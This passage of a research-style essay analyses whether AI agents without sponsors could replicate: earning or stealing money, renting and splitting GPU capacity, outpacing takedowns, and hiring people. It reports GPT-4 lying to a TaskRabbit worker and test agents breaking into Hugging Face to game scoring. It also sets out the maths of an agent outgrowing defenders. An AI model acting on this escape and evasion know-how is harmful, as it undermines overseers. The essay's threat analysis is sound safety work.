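Each new server inherited a slightly altered level of caution, which determined how much money it kept in reserve before buying another server. Contrary to Dogariu and Pouwelse's expectation, the more cautious servers did not survive periods without income any better. The less cautious ones reproduced about 50% faster while money was coming in. The periods without income were probably too short to put them at a disadvantage, and longer ones might have reversed the result.

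To break even outside the simulation, the business would have to charge about €245 a month per terabyte of storage, roughly ten times the commercial price. The researchers suggest that people might pay this to keep material online that other companies would remove. They leave the problem of collecting payment to future work.

The group also still had something like a sponsor. Every minute, each server checked a shared code repository and installed whatever it found there, so whoever controlled the repository could have shut down the group with one update. All the servers also depended on one marketplace. The experiment shows that a program with no intelligence can handle the bookkeeping of replication, as long as customers and a willing seller already exist.

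With $10,000, an agent could run Kimi K3 on one B300 machine for about six days.

### Is payment the easy place to stop them?

Segerie (2024) argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that people were neglecting the danger of agents that pay for their own copies. If a chip costs a dollar an hour, he reasoned, the number of agents will grow exponentially once an agent can steadily earn that much. He expected the number to level off eventually, but thought it might by then be impossible to remove the agents.

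A dollar an hour would only keep the first agent running, and the agent would need to earn more to pay for a copy. In 2026, that was also far too little for an agent to run its own copy of the best open model. But Segerie's post led to a useful argument in the comments about where people could best intervene.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, thought the danger was overrated. He accepted that it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power. The more work the agents did, the easier they would be to detect. If they spent millions of dollars on computing, they would in effect be a large criminal organisation, which the authorities have many ways of finding. They would also have to improve as fast as the leading developers, with far fewer chips, or be left behind.

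Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed about payment. He said that to block legitimate access to computing power, governments would have to control who can buy or rent a machine with eight H100s, and he doubted that this would be easy. Another participant said they had rented three such machines the week before without an identity check.

Hjalmar Wijk of METR, one of the researchers behind the original tests of autonomous replication, thought it would take an extreme effort to prevent agents with money and some human help from getting chips, because large numbers of untracked chips were already scattered around the world. Even if the United States and its allies became very strict, other countries might adopt looser rules, perhaps to attract AI researchers frustrated by the new controls. He concluded that rogue agents of roughly human ability might be difficult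 to shut down completely, even with a concerted global effort.

Wijk did not expect rogue agents to get 5% or more of the world's AI chips, or enough to compete with a well-resourced legitimate company. He thought the world could exclude them from most of the supply, and that their position would worsen as manufacturers and governments took more care over newer and better chips. He also did not claim that the skills needed to survive in this way would be enough to take over or cause significant damage.

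With these limits, Wijk's position is largely compatible with Ngo's. Wijk was mainly asking whether agents could get any computing power, while Ngo was asking whether they could get enough to matter. These amounts could be far apart. Five percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would be a million, which would cost about $17.5 billion a year to rent. Large scale, as defined earlier, begins at about 6,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.03% of the world total, so an agent could stay far below Wijk's limit and still have as much computing power as a large organisation.

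In this middle range, Ngo's argument gets stronger as spending grows. A customer who spends $582,000 a year on one machine is unremarkable, but one who spends $100 million probably has to negotiate contracts, and the seller has good reason to find out who they are. So controlling payments would probably work poorly for eliminating small groups of agents but fairly well for keeping them small. Nobody has tested this, and it depends on whether sellers actually check who their customers are.

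Greenblatt and Ngo also disagreed about what would happen if governments slowed down AI development. Ngo argued that a world capable of pausing AI would also find it easy to restrict rogue agents. Greenblatt thought rogue agents might be harder to cut off than companies are to slow down, because companies have human employees and are easier to track. He guessed that capable rogue agents might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. A slowdown could also leave many chips idle, which would recreate the "dry tinder" in Karnofsky's appendix.

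The more immediate obstacle in 2026 was that other customers had already taken the chips. Akash (2026), the open marketplace that published Narahari's guide, had only 8 of its 40 listed H200s available on August 7, all from one provider, at an average of $4.37 an hour. Eight H200s can run GLM-5.2 but not Kimi K3. By October the price had fallen to $3.85, but Narahari still described the supply as thin. One marketplace is a small sample, and larger sellers surely had more. But a shortage is worst for buyers who cannot sign long contracts, such as an agent without a legal identity.

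### Splitting a model across ordinary connections

If an agent cannot get one machine with enough memory, it might divide the model among several smaller ones. Greenblatt guessed that the weights of a very large model might take up 5 terabytes, which would need about 8 to 12 machines with eight H100s each. Data centres normally link such machines with very fast, specialised connections, but Greenblatt suggested that an ordinary data-centre internet connection, carrying a gigabyte a second, might be enough.

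This could work because a model processes each token in layers. The first machine holds the first few layers, the second machine holds the next few, and so on. The weights never have to move, and each machine passes the next one only an intermediate result for each token, known as the *residual stream*.

A calculation in the thread tried this out on an even larger model, with 10 trillion parameters of one byte each, divided among 20 machines:

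1. The intermediate result for a token consists of 32,768 numbers. At one byte each, that is about 33 kilobytes.
2. A connection of one gigabyte a second can therefore carry about 30,000 tokens a second. Allowing for imperfect conditions, the calculation halves this to 15,000.
3. The model uses a quarter of its parameters for each token, or 2.5 trillion, and each of them requires two operations. That makes 5 trillion operations per token, or 250 billion for each of the 20 machines.
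4. At 15,000 tokens a second, each machine performs 3.75 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.
5. Eight H100s can perform about 16 × 10¹⁵ a second at this precision, so the connection lets them work at a little under a quarter of their maximum speed.

The conclusion was that the arrangement is borderline but probably works. A quarter of the maximum speed is tolerable, since chips rarely reach full speed when running a model. But the result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the connection is half as fast, the chips do half as much work. The same happens if the model uses half as many of its parameters for each token, because each machine then has less to do for every 33 kilobytes it receives.

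Models have moved in that direction. Kimi K3 uses only one in 27 of its parameters for each token, compared with one in four in the example. With K3's ratio, the chips in the example would run at about 3.5% of their maximum speed. The agent would pay for 20 machines but get less work from them than one machine could do at full speed. K3 itself would do somewhat better because it fits on four machines.

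Delay is another problem. A model cannot start writing the next token until the previous one has passed through all 20 machines. If each step takes 10 milliseconds, a full pass takes a fifth of a second, so each conversation advances at only five tokens a second. To reach the full 15,000 tokens a second, the machines would need to handle 3,000 conversations at once. A large group of agents could perhaps do that, but a single agent would be very slow and would leave nearly all of its expensive chips idle.

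Newer chips avoid the problem, since one machine with eight B300s can hold all of K3. But these are among the chips that Wijk expected sellers and governments to handle most carefully, and Narahari notes that few are available on the open marketplace.

### Compared with the largest data centres

By 2026, companies were building data centres that each draw about a gigawatt of electricity. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so a one-gigawatt site with similar equipment would hold about 900,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 28,000 clusters of 32 chips, each able to run Kimi K3. The eight H200s available on Akash in August, which are about as fast as eight H100s, would provide less than a thousandth of a percent of that site's computing power.

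A successful agent with $100 million a year could rent about 5,700 H100s, enough for 180 clusters, or 0.6% of the data centre. With $1 billion a year, it could rent about 6% of the data centre, if that many chips were available.

Even an equal number of chips would be less useful if they were scattered. Separate machines can each run copies of an existing model, but training a new one requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, which is why data centres have such fast internal connections. This supports Ngo's point about keeping up with the leading developers, because a scattered group of agents could grow in number for some time while its model fell further behind theirs.

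An agent that started with one 32-chip cluster would need seven or eight doublings to reach 5,700 H100s, and almost 15 to match the data centre. For each doubling, it would have to find as many free chips as it already had.

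## Estimating what theft adds and how pursuit limits it

An agent that cannot earn enough might steal instead. Many people already steal using only a network connection, and the amount they take gives a rough base rate. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) says victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of that total. About $11.4 billion of the losses involved cryptocurrency, which an agent can hold without a bank account.

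The total is about a quarter of Anthropic's $81 billion run rate. It would be enough to give 20 organisations $1 billion a year each, or 200 organisations $100 million each, so online crime certainly involves enough money to make an agent rich. But the average complaint was for $20,699, and the money went to an unknown number of criminals, who also had expenses. Most of them presumably got far less than $100 million.

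Cryptocurrency investment scams caused the largest losses, at $7.2 billion. According to the FBI, organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of these scams, using victims of human trafficking as forced labour. Much of the work is exchanging messages with the people being scammed, which a language model can do very cheaply. This is probably the best reason to think that an agent could outdo human criminals, although those groups can rent the same models.

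The FBI counted 22,364 online crime complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of total losses. The true share could well be higher, since victims can't always tell whether they are dealing with a person or a program. But in nearly all of these cases, the AI presumably had a human sponsor, the criminal who was using it.

### Billions in twenty minutes

The largest thefts are far bigger than any ordinary fraud. On or about October 29, 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, reports that most of the money left in about 20 minutes. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service attributed the theft to a North Korean hacking group.

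The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the February 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit to North Korea. Another exchange, Bitget, lost $387 million in September 2026 and also suspects North Korea, according to Grigera Naón's *North Korea accused of plundering Bitget for $387 million* (2026).

These thefts show that people can steal very large sums without being physically present, and that an agent would not necessarily have to grow step by step. Growing from $10,000 to $6.3 billion takes a little over 19 doublings, or more than a year and a half at one doubling a month. The Binance thieves, who needed no customers, took that much in less than an hour.

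They did have a state behind them. TRM Labs attributes 85% of the value stolen in cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 to North Korea, up from 7% in 2020. White (2026) writes in *It's always North Korea* that the country is behind almost every cryptocurrency theft of this size. If skill and an internet connection were enough, other groups of talented hackers would probably appear more often among the biggest thieves. A state can protect its hackers from arrest and keep their computers where foreign police cannot seize them. An AI agent cannot be arrested, so it would have part of this protection without a state, but its computers would be in somebody's data centre, and the owner could switch them off.

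North Korea's hackers also rely on other people to turn stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Michael Barnhart, a researcher quoted by Greig, says the hackers quickly pass the cryptocurrency to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and that the launderers then bear the risk. The laundering of the Binance money was largely automated, but the co-founder of Elliptic, another tracing company, thought that people were overseeing it and that an AI agent was probably not in charge.

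The thieves have been much slower to spend the money than to steal it. Sinkewicz's *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto* (2026) reports that more than $2.7 billion had been frozen by mid-November. AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) reports that four weeks after the theft, the launderers were only getting closer to cashing out some of the money.

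An agent might not need to convert stolen cryptocurrency to cash, because some companies accept it as payment for servers. According to TRM Labs, the thieves still held $2.4 billion in currencies that no issuer can freeze. At $2 an hour each, that sum would rent about 137,000 H100s for a year. But the FBI has published the thieves' addresses and asked the industry to refuse money from them. An order that large would almost certainly be noticed, though a small purchase might not be.

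### Adding theft to the growth loop

Let *f* be the growth factor *r* × *h* × *s* from the loop of earning, holding and buying. If an agent spends *M* on computing in one round and also steals *T*, it can spend *fM* + *T* in the next. When *f* is below 1, its spending per round settles at

*M* = *T* / (1 − *f*).

With the figures used earlier (*r* = 1.5, *h* = 0.8, *s* = 0.8), *f* is 0.96. An agent that stole $10,000 a round would settle at $250,000 a round, because it would earn back most of what it spent. So a little theft can sustain a fairly large operation even if its honest business would slowly fail on its own.

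But theft also gives people a reason to hunt for the agent. If this lowers *s*, the share of copies that survive each round, from 0.8 to 0.7, then *f* falls to 0.84 and spending settles at only $62,500. A single large theft would not sustain the agent indefinitely either, because with *f* at 0.96, half of the money would be gone after 17 rounds. If *f* is above 1, the agent only needs to steal enough to get started.

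### What agents could steal in simulation

The best measurements of AI theft involve *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. Their code is public, and a flaw can let a stranger take the money, so researchers can run an agent on a simulated blockchain and count how much it would have stolen. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested ten models on 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models exploited 207 of them and took $550 million in simulated money.

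Because some of the models might have learned about these thefts in training, Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts that thieves exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, or 56%, and took up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, models could exploit only 2% of them, taking about $5,000.

Xiao and colleagues calculate that the money models took in simulated thefts doubled every 1.3 months. This rate reflects how many past thefts successive models could repeat, not how fast a criminal business would grow, and the growth has to stop once models can repeat them all. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the total, which is why the money rose 920-fold while the success rate rose only 28-fold. Without those two, the models would have taken about $370,000.

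A second experiment is more relevant to whether theft would be profitable. Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently created contracts that had no known flaws. Each model found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's inference cost $3,476, so its *r* was about 1.06.

Even this small profit depends on the agent reaching the money before anyone else. Four days after the models found one of the flaws, a thief independently exploited it and took about $1,000. In the other case, someone rescued the money and returned it to its owners. The contracts were also selected from six months of new ones on a large blockchain, partly because each had at least $1,000 available to trade. If an agent found as much money every six months, it would take about $7,400 a year, less than the $8,760 cost of running it all year at a dollar an hour.

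Today's models would do better. *CyberChainBench* (June 2026), a test with 541 cases, found that the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, reached the full simulated profit earlier and more reliably than the others. In a separate task, most models detected between 31% and 38% of the flaws, whether each case cost five cents or $1.77, so spending more didn't make up for weaker reasoning.

Defenders can use the same models, and they know which contracts they need to check. Scanning a contract with GPT-5 cost an average of $1.22, so a developer could check a new one for about that much. A thief would also have to pay to scan contracts without flaws, which brought the cost of finding each flawed one to $1,738. But some developers will not check their contracts, and others are hard to warn. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of one flawed contract and had no way to contact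 those of the other.

The simulations also leave out the most profitable kinds of theft. Xiao and colleagues excluded cases involving stolen keys or deception, whereas TRM Labs says most of what North Korea steals comes from a few break-ins into companies' systems. The $4.6 million is therefore not an upper limit on what an agent could steal.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents were trying to get past the test's scoring, not to make money.

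Human attackers have also begun using agents much more. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. In early December, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. These warnings are good evidence that AI makes attacks cheaper, but weaker evidence about agents without sponsors, because people chose the targets and could collect the money.

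### Starting copies faster than others shut them down

A thief that steals a lot has to survive long enough to use it. Qu and colleagues express this as a *persistence condition*:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the number of new working copies an agent starts in a given time, and λ_takedown, the *takedown rate*, is the number of running copies others shut down in the same time.

Suppose an agent has 100 copies and each starts a new one every ten days on average, so λ_spawn is 10 a day. If defenders shut down 8% of the copies each day, λ_takedown is 8 a day. The group grows by 2% a day and doubles in about 35 days. If defenders shut down 12% a day instead, the group halves in about the same time.

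Under these assumptions, a lasting change in the takedown rate matters more than a single raid. If a raid removed 90 of the 100 copies and defenders then went back to shutting down 8% a day, the remaining 10 would grow back to 100 in less than four months.

The condition is about averages, though, and a small group can die out through bad luck. If copies start and stop independently at constant rates, and λ_spawn is the larger rate, the chance that a group of *N* copies eventually dies out is

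(λ_takedown / λ_spawn)^*N*.

With rates of 8 and 10, a single copy has an 80% chance of leaving no survivors. The chance is about 11% for ten copies and practically zero for a hundred. A raid will therefore usually succeed in the end if it misses one copy, but not if it misses ten.

Real copies may not be independent. If they all use the same wallet, supplier or source of software updates, losing it could stop every copy at once. An agent that rents its servers also needs money to make new copies. It can have a high λ_spawn for a while by spending its savings, as the simulated video servers did when they multiplied without any income.

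### Does growth attract pursuit?

If Ngo is right that busier agents are easier to detect, growing could get an agent caught. Defenders would also have far more AI and computing power than the agent. Epoch AI's central estimate was that OpenAI alone could have run 7 million "digital workers" in late 2025. That would be 7,000 workers for each copy of a rogue agent with a thousand copies, but this advantage would help only if OpenAI or somebody else assigned enough of them to look for the agent.

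A common reply is that being noticed doesn't matter once an agent has spread too widely for anyone to remove it. Qu and colleagues argue similarly that control by cloud companies and governments "affects prevalence, not existence", and they mention botnets as a precedent.

Whether growth helps or hurts the agent depends on how the takedown rate changes with the number of copies. Let *N* be the number of copies and *b* the number of new copies that each one starts per day, so that λ_spawn = *bN*. There are three simple possibilities:

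- Defenders can shut down at most *D* copies a day, however many there are. An agent escapes their control once *N* > *D* / *b*. If *b* is 0.1 and *D* is 50, it needs more than 500 copies.
- Each copy faces the same daily risk, *d*, whatever the size of the group. The agent grows if *b* > *d* and shrinks if *b* < *d*, and its size makes no difference.
- Each copy's daily risk rises with the size of the group and equals *cN*. The group stops growing at *N* = *b* / *c*. If *b* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.0001, it levels off at 1,000 copies.

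If defenders have a fixed capacity, an agent's best defence is to grow quickly. If the risk rises with size, an agent can survive indefinitely but cannot become large. Qu and colleagues' point about prevalence and existence fits this last case, and it could be right without supporting the claim that internet access is enough to acquire resources on a large scale.

Crime statistics suggest that pursuit does increase with the size of the theft. Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reports that the FBI team that tries to stop stolen money handled 3,900 incidents in 2025, involving $1.16 billion, and froze 58% of it. The average incident involved nearly $300,000, about 14 times the average loss in the million complaints the FBI received that year. Most online thieves therefore had little to fear from this team. By contrast, the Secret Service says that after the Binance theft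 it was working with the industry to freeze the money within minutes.

More pursuit does not always freeze a larger share of the stolen money or stop the thieves. About 42% of the Binance money was frozen, a smaller share than in the FBI team's much smaller cases. After years of sanctions and investigations, North Korea stole $7.4 billion in 2026, more than in all the years from 2017 to 2025 combined. A state that shelters its hackers is an unusually hard target, but some private criminals have also survived pursuit. In February 2024, police from several countries seized servers belonging to LockBit, a group that locks victims' files and demands payment. The FBI still lists LockBit among the ten types of ransomware that victims reported most often in 2025.

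### The return of Emotet

The Emotet botnet is a better test because the authorities tried to remove it completely. Its operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. In January 2021, police and prosecutors from eight countries took control of its servers. American prosecutors said it had infected more than 1.6 million computers in the previous nine and a half months. In April, the authorities used the seized servers to remove Emotet from the computers that still had it.

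Emotet reappeared in November 2021, ten months after the takedown. Another botnet, TrickBot, helped rebuild it by installing it on computers TrickBot had already infected. By March 2022, researchers at the internet company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected computers, 8% of the earlier figure, though the two counts used different methods. Emotet never seems to have regained its former size, and it had mostly gone quiet by mid-2023.

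Emotet's history gives each side some support. A large international operation failed to get rid of the botnet permanently, as Qu and colleagues would expect. But it did stop the botnet for ten months and probably kept it much smaller afterwards. The risk to each infected computer must have changed a lot over time, so neither a fixed takedown rate nor a fixed capacity describes the case well.

After Emotet's servers were gone, some of its operators were still free to rebuild it, and they had their software and criminal contacts. An agent without a sponsor would have no such operators. If defenders shut down every copy, it could return only if a person had kept the program or the agent had hidden a backup that could start by itself. But if even one copy of a capable agent survived, that copy could do the rebuilding.

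The copy would have a harder time than Emotet finding computers to run on. Emotet could run on an ordinary office PC, but Kimi K3 needs a machine that rents for about $66 an hour. Such machines are much rarer than PCs, and their owners have good reason to find out why one is busy.

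## Judging what hired and persuaded people can do for it

People can do many things that an agent cannot do alone. A person can open a bank account, sign a lease, rent servers in their own name or carry a machine into a building. Semafor notes that AI safety activists have often warned that agents could be dangerous even without bodies because they could pay humans to work for them. If an agent can reliably direct people, it is no longer confined to digital acts, and the limits of a network connection matter much less than how many people it can hire or persuade and how well it can manage them.

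Helpers also cost money. The Fable 5 freelancer in the earlier example had to keep 88% of its revenue to avoid shrinking. If a helper with a bank account raised the share the agent could keep from 87% to 97%, the agent could pay the helper nearly 10% of its revenue. At an average of $100 per contract, the helper would get less than $10 per contract for being legally responsible for the agent's business. An agent that earned more could offer more.

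### Paying for errands

OpenAI's March 2023 safety report on GPT-4 described a test in which the Alignment Research Center had the model seek help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. The task was to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether GPT-4 was a robot. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

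Many retellings left out how much the testers helped. Later that year, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reviewed the evaluators' account and pointed out that a person had suggested TaskRabbit to GPT-4 and operated the website for it. GPT-4 wrote the messages, including the lie. The test is good evidence that a model could fool a stranger in a short exchange, but not that it could find, hire and pay a worker.

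A website called RentAHuman now makes those other steps easy. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, reports that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched it on February 1, 2026. People list their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent can search the list, message someone directly or advertise a task. The site holds the payment until the worker sends proof of the work, usually a photograph that records the time or place, and then pays in cryptocurrency, site credits or ordinary money. An agent that can send stablecoins may therefore not need a bank account to hire someone.

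By March 11, more than 590,000 people had signed up, but the site had only 11,300 open tasks, or one for every 52 people. Tani said workers had completed about 5,500 jobs, fewer than one for every hundred sign-ups. Semafor lists tasks such as counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100 an hour. One agent that was helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

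Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that the journalist Reece Rogers tried to get work on the site for two days and earned nothing. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, no agent contacted him even when he charged $5 an hour, so he applied for jobs himself. He got no reply about one that offered $10 for listening to a podcast and posting about it. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him.

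The flowers were an advertisement for an AI start-up. Becher reports Rogers' conclusion that human founders who wanted publicity often closely directed the supposedly independent agents. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) also says that an agent on the site usually works for a company or developer. So most of the agents had sponsors, and the 5,500 completed jobs are weak evidence of what an agent could do with its own money.

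The site was still running in the summer. JURIST reports more than 776,000 sign-ups by July, and the start-up investor Y Combinator lists the company as active, with a team of three. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* says the company now collects data for AI and robotics companies and is experimenting with an AI-managed laundromat. Liteplo's profile there claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of the launch. The only subscription Becher mentions is a verified account for $9.99 a month. If the money came from these subscriptions, about 2,000 people were paying, and many were presumably workers looking for jobs.

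An agent with some cryptocurrency could now plausibly hire a stranger for small errands, such as delivering a parcel or photographing a building. Willing people don't seem hard to find, but their labour is expensive for an agent. An hour of pigeon counting costs as much as 30 hours of running the cheap model that Qu and colleagues describe, and the Fable 5 freelancer, which makes $12 profit per contract, would have to finish two or three contracts to pay for that hour.

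### A shop run by an agent

A single errand might be enough for Yudkowsky's laboratory scenario, but building a large business would take people who come back every day. The best evidence on whether an agent can manage such people comes from Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that Andon Labs opened in April 2026 as a much larger successor to its vending machines. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the company signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit.

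Luna chose the name, logo, stock, prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It also advertised for staff on the job site Indeed and interviewed the applicants. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that one applicant, Felix Johnson, asked during his interview whether he would ever speak to a human, and Luna told him no. He took the job anyway. So did another employee, who said in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* that her phone interview had gone smoothly, but that she found it jarring when Luna revealed only near the end that it was an AI.

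The founders did the parts that required a legal person, along with some that required good judgement:

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the stock, prices and opening hours | Luna |
| Advertising jobs, interviewing and selecting staff | Luna |
| Signing the lease | Andon Labs |
| Getting permits | Luna, with help from Andon Labs |
| Employing and paying the staff | Andon Labs |
| Approving large purchases | Andon Labs |
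| Unpacking goods, stocking shelves and greeting customers | The staff |

In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna similarly said that it referred major decisions, such as a change of opening hours, to a "board" of people at Andon Labs. An agent's account of itself is not always reliable, but Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* also reports that the company's operations team approves significant purchases.

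Many of Luna's mistakes would have been minor for a human manager with some experience. It forgot to schedule anyone for one of the shop's first days and had to find an employee at the last minute. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions that Luna tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan because of a system error. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes another mistake. In an interview with NBC, Luna explained why a certain brand of tea suited the shop, although the shop did not sell tea at the time. It admitted this by email a few minutes later.

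The shop has also lost money. Less than two weeks after it opened, Luna was predicting a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, though the founders thought this unlikely. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports that after about four months, Luna had sold 800 products for roughly $25,000, had spent about $26,000 on inference alone, and had just under $62,000 of its budget left.

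Comparing sales with inference costs makes the shop look better than it was, because Luna also had to buy the goods it sold. Luna told Sherwood News that it was aiming for an average margin in the mid-30s. At a 35% margin, sales of $25,000 would leave about $8,750 after paying for the goods, a third of the inference bill. Luna would have needed sales of around $74,000 to cover that bill, before any wages or rent.

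The remaining budget probably makes the shop look better than it should, too. If Luna spent $38,000 more than it took in, its total spending was about $63,000. After $26,000 for inference and about $16,000 for the goods it sold, that leaves $21,000, or some $5,000 a month, for unsold stock, furniture, wages and rent. That is not much for a shop with staff in an expensive part of San Francisco. Johnson told Axios (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026) that the company would cover rent and operations for three years, so at least some of these costs presumably never came out of Luna's budget.

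The results seem to have stayed poor. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December 2, 2026, shows the shop's screen with the name of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, and the figure $26,247.21. If that was the remaining budget, Luna had lost about another $35,000 since the September report. If it was total sales, the shop had sold very little since then.

New shops run by people also often lose money in their first year, and the founders never expected this one to be lucrative. Its sales may also have benefited from publicity that an ordinary boutique wouldn't get. In Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote, "The novelty brings people in once." An agent whose shop was one of thousands run by agents would not have that advantage.

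### Managing people it cannot meet

In August 2026, Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the staff handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but the handbook had disappeared from Luna's memory. For months, Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training without taking further action. Andon Labs then told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was right for the job. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

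The employee's lateness was easy to detect because Luna could watch the shop through security cameras. It had tightened the rules on phones after seeing an employee use one during a quiet period, but it could not remember a rule and enforce it over several weeks. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), one of the staff said it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that some other employees found working for an AI "nauseating" and "disgusting", and that Petersson blamed the shop's losses partly on lenient management.

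A simple calculation shows why follow-through matters. Suppose a job pays *w*, doing it properly costs the worker *e* in time and effort, and the agent has a probability *q* of catching someone who fakes it. A worker who fakes the job gets paid unless the agent catches them. If the agent can punish them only by refusing to pay, a purely selfish worker does the job properly when

*w* − *e* > (1 − *q*)*w*, that is, when *q* > *e* / *w*.

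For a $20 errand that takes $12 worth of effort, the agent has to catch more than 60% of fakes to make faking less profitable than doing the work. If its only evidence is an easily faked photograph, it may have to pay much more or accept a lot of bad work.

A regular employee also has future work to lose. If that is worth *F* to them, the condition becomes

*q* > *e* / (*w* + *F*).

With *F* at $100, the agent needs to catch only 10% of fakes. This is a good reason to build a lasting organisation instead of hiring strangers for single errands. But *F* depends on the worker believing that the agent will still be there next month, will still have money, and will act on what it sees. An agent without a sponsor could disappear whenever somebody closed its server account, and workers could not sue it for unpaid wages. Luna never had to earn that trust, because a company guaranteed everyone's pay.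 Even so, it forgave so much lateness that workers had less reason to fear losing *F*.

Permanent staff also correct the agent's mistakes. Luna wanted no price tags, so that customers would have to phone it to ask what anything cost, but Schäfer reports that the staff overruled this and put prices on the goods. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The staff later set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for its odder purchases. A person hired for an hour to accept the egg delivery would have had no reason to check whether the café could cook them.

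This makes it harder to judge the agents' performance, since the staff deserve some of the credit for keeping the shop and the café open. But the agents found and hired those people, and any human manager relies on staff in much the same way. Mona also did some of the official work that a distant manager might find hardest. Sources reports that it handles Swedish permit filings, and Lichtenberg reports that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

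Another objection is that computers already manage people on a huge scale. Uber's software assigns work to millions of drivers and couriers whom no manager ever meets, and uses customers' ratings and location data to check their work. This is good evidence that an agent could coordinate a very large workforce if the jobs were simple and nearly identical. But Uber is a company, so it can sign contracts, accept card payments and appear in court. It also spent years and billions of investors' dollars attracting enough drivers and customers for the system to work.

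Supervision by an agent isn't especially cheap at present either. Luna's inference cost about $6,500 a month, or $78,000 a year, roughly what a human shop manager in San Francisco might earn. The price will probably fall, and better models make better managers. When Andon Labs gave other models the same lateness problem, it concluded that the most advanced would have made the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones would have been more hesitant. If one model that cost a tenth as much could run ten shops properly, supervision would cost far less per shop.

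Better models may not solve the problem of secrecy. Suppose everyone who works for an agent knows something that would lead the authorities to shut it down, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With *n* people, the chance that nobody reports it for a year is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for ten people and about 5% for 300. A workforce of 300 is not large for a business that brings in $100 million a year, since each person would have to bring in over $300,000. The 1% is only a guess, but workers who have never met their employer have little reason to be loyal to it, and any of them might talk to the police to protect themselves.

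The agent might do most of the office work itself and employ fewer people. It could also not tell its workers who employs them, and people do sometimes work for an organisation without knowing who is behind it. But workers who don't know what a job is for cannot correct mistakes as Luna's and Mona's staff did.

An agent with a legal business might not need to hide that it is an AI. Andon Market had a sign announcing that an AI ran it, and hundreds of thousands of people signed up to RentAHuman knowing that software might hire them. But people who know that an AI runs a business can easily ask who owns it. Andon Labs owned Andon Market. An agent that couldn't name an owner would have trouble finding a landlord, and if a human owned the business, the agent would have a sponsor.

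### Changing people's minds

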